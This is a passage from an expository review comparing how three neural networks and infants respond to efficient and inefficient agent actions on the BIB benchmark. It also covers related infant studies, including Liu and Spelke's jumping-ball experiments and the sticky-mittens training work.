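The 2021 test compares the two numbers in the right-hand column, which are equal. The 2023 test compares the numbers within each row, and by that measure the network seems to predict that each agent will act as it did before. But the network makes large errors whatever the irrational agent does. It has neither extended the efficiency principle to that agent nor learned to predict its detours. Neither failure would be surprising for a kind of agent missing from its training.

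A network that predicted the irrational agent would continue its detours should have a low error in the bottom right-hand cell, and so score well above chance on the 2021 test. Of the three networks, only BC-MLP clearly does, at 73.8%, so the 2023 description fits it better than it fits the other two.

The papers also measured surprise differently. The 2021 scores count correct pairs over 1,000 episodes, while the 2023 comparison averages the size of the surprise over the few videos that infants saw. Stojnic and colleagues standardised these averages within each task, which removes any overall difference in surprise between the two agents. They also retrained the networks, though they report that the results on the full benchmark were consistent with the earlier ones. The invented example is therefore one possible way to reconcile the results, and confirming it would require the four average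 errors for each real network.

### A baseline that beats every network

Stojnic and colleagues also calculated how far each network was from the infants overall. They converted looking times and prediction errors to z-scores, which express a value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for its task. They then compared the average z-scores for the unexpected outcome over the six tasks:

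error = √[ (1/6) × Σ (m − i)² ]

Here m is the network's average z-score on a task, i is the infants' average, and Σ adds up the squared differences over the tasks. The error was 0.297 for Video-RNN, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. A hypothetical baseline that scores 0 on every task, meaning that both outcomes are always equally surprising to it, had an error of only 0.143.

Stojnic and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks have little in common with infants. The comparison is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the formula penalises a network for having stronger expectations than infants, even when those expectations are correct. With m = 0, the error is the typical size of the infants' scores, 0.143. These scores are small partly because infants' attention wanders for reasons unrelated to the videos. A network whose responses matched the infants' pattern exactly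 but were three times as strong would have an error of 2 × 0.143 = 0.286, almost the same as Video-RNN's.

On the efficient-agent task, the networks responded in the same direction as infants but more strongly, so the formula counts some of their success as error. The results for individual tasks are better evidence of a real difference between the networks and infants, especially on the preference task, where none of the three networks showed the infants' expectation about objects.

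### Could infants simply prefer certain movements?

Passing the efficiency task does not show that a network or an infant infers goals. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the causes of infants' longer looking as "hotly debated". On a rich interpretation, infants look longer because they recognise that an action is a poor way to reach a goal. Leaner interpretations attribute the longer looking to how new the movement looks, what infants have often seen before, or what they can do themselves.

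In BIB's efficiency task, infants looked longer at the detour even though it was the more familiar path, so a preference for novelty cannot explain the result. A preference for familiar or curved movements could explain it, but infants with that preference would also look longer at the irrational agent's detour. The irrational agent therefore serves as a control, like the needless jumps in the jumping-circle study, but infants' responses to the two agents were too similar to rule out such a preference.

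Liu and Spelke provide better evidence from three experiments, each with 20 six-month-olds. A red ball with a face set off towards a blue cone, a barrier fell in its way, and the ball backed up and jumped over it. The barriers were 3 to 6 units high during habituation. At test, the barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball made either a high jump, which infants had seen before, or a new low jump that was just as effective. Infants looked at the high jump for an average of 16.2 seconds and at the low jump for 11.4.

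Both test jumps were curved, so infants could not have told them apart by expecting agents to travel in straight lines. In the second experiment, the barriers were beyond the cone, where they blocked nothing. Infants looked at the high and low jumps for about the same time (11.2 and 12.8 seconds), so they had no general preference for high or fast movements. The difference between the two experiments was statistically significant (p = .042), but it weakened (p = .081) when Liu and Spelke removed one infant with an unusually large influence on the result.

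The third experiment combined the needless jumps of the second with the test from the first. Infants first saw the ball jump over nothing, then meet a low barrier for the first time. They again looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds) than at the lower one (10.2 seconds). They could not have learned during the experiment that this ball moved efficiently, or that it always jumped just high enough to clear a barrier. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants assume agents will act efficiently in a new situation, however those agents acted before.

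This result counts against several lean explanations, but it does not settle whether infants infer goals. An observer whose only expectation was that motion is efficient would also disregard the ball's history and predict the low jump. A supporter of the goal-based reading could answer that the test reveals a goal, since the ball heads straight for the cone before the barrier stops it. The experiment would need a second possible target to separate these explanations. Liu and Spelke also acknowledge that infants may have judged only the length or indirectness of the path, with no wider notion of effort.

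*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis of 76 studies, found that infants' looking depended independently on whether an event was unexpected and whether it looked new. This supports violation of expectation as a method, but it does not identify the expectation behind any particular result, because an inefficient movement can violate a rule about motion as well as an inference about a goal.

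### What infants may learn from watching

Infants could also have learned from experience to expect efficient action. By 11 months, they have watched people cross rooms and reach for things every day, and this may serve the same role as a network's background training. Liu and Spelke accept that their experiments do not show how infants acquire their expectations.

The agents' unusual appearance is a weak argument against this explanation. Infants have little experience of faceless shapes on a grid, but they may apply what they learned from people. Video-RNN had learned about agents only from examples, yet it kept almost all of its accuracy on the efficiency controls when the agents and objects had new shapes. Infants' success with unfamiliar agents shows that their expectation is general, but not that it is unlearned or involves goals.

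### Do infants learn from their own reaching?

Three-month-olds are useful for studying the role of experience because they cannot yet reach for and pick up objects. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave infants of this age "sticky mittens", covered in Velcro so that toys would stick to them. Infants who used the mittens before watching another person grasp toys responded to a change in the person's goal, but infants who watched first did not. Infants who had made more purposeful contact with the toys were also more sensitive to the goal, which suggests that they drew on their own reaches to understand other people's.

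In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) gave three-month-olds sticky mittens to practise picking up toys with nothing in the way. The infants then watched a person reach over a barrier for an object. At test, trained infants looked longer at an inefficient reach than at an efficient one, but infants without successful practice did not.

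The practice involved no barriers, so it could hardly have taught infants when a detour is necessary. Skerry and colleagues suggest that it helped the infants recognise what the person was trying to get, and that the infants already assumed that people act efficiently and applied that assumption.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the two are connected in infants. If infants only expected hands to take short paths, practice at picking up toys should have made little difference. Practice may instead have made hands and toys more interesting, so that infants paid enough attention to notice the detour. Interest alone would not make them look longer at one reach than the other, but it could reveal an expectation about paths they already had.

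The effects of the training are also narrow. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) point out that trained infants attribute goals to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same objects. An infant who had learned a general concept of goal-directed action should not need such a close match.

They also tested 152 three-month-olds who had no training. These infants showed no strong preference between efficient and inefficient reaches when the person only picked up an object and moved it. They looked longer at inefficient reaches when the person's touch visibly changed the object, but not when the change came after a delay and without contact. Seeing that an action had an effect seems to have helped them much as practice did. Infants therefore do not need to have performed an action themselves to expect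 it to be efficient.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports a similar finding for goals. Untrained three-month-olds did not assume that a person was reaching for an object rather than a place. They learned that she wanted the object if she kept reaching for it in different positions, and that she wanted the place if she kept reaching there whatever it contained. They inferred neither goal from passive movements. Before the test, BIB's preference task does not show whether the agent wants the object or the place, so the 11-month-olds must have already assumed it was the object. Woo's results suggest that infants may acquire this assumption between three and 11 months.

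Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reviewed studies of infants who cannot yet reach and analysed the pooled data. They describe two findings that seem to conflict: training brings out expectations about goals and efficiency, but untrained infants also have them under some conditions. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, in *Exploring infant action processing*, cite this work as a reason to think that training may help by giving infants information about causes or regularities, rather than through the movement itself.

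Other researchers still give motor skill a larger role. *The sticky mittens paradigm* cites evidence that six-month-olds who are better at reaching are also better at predicting where another person's reach will end, though it warns that most such evidence is correlational. *What do infants understand of others' action* (2014) credits infants with less, arguing that "action understanding" covers a mixture of association and prediction mechanisms that researchers should not confuse with attributing intentions.

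A study of older children gives the motor account some support. *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation* tested how preschoolers and adults respond when a person grasps a hammer in a way that makes it easy or awkward to then pound a peg. Adults' eye movements, pupil size and brain activity differed between the two grasps, but preschoolers' did not. Children of this age also have trouble planning efficient grasps themselves.

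This is compatible with the finding that six-month-olds expect efficient jumps. The length of a detour is visible on the screen, but recognizing the extra effort a bad grip causes requires planning the next movement. A child could expect people to act efficiently and still not know which grip is efficient.
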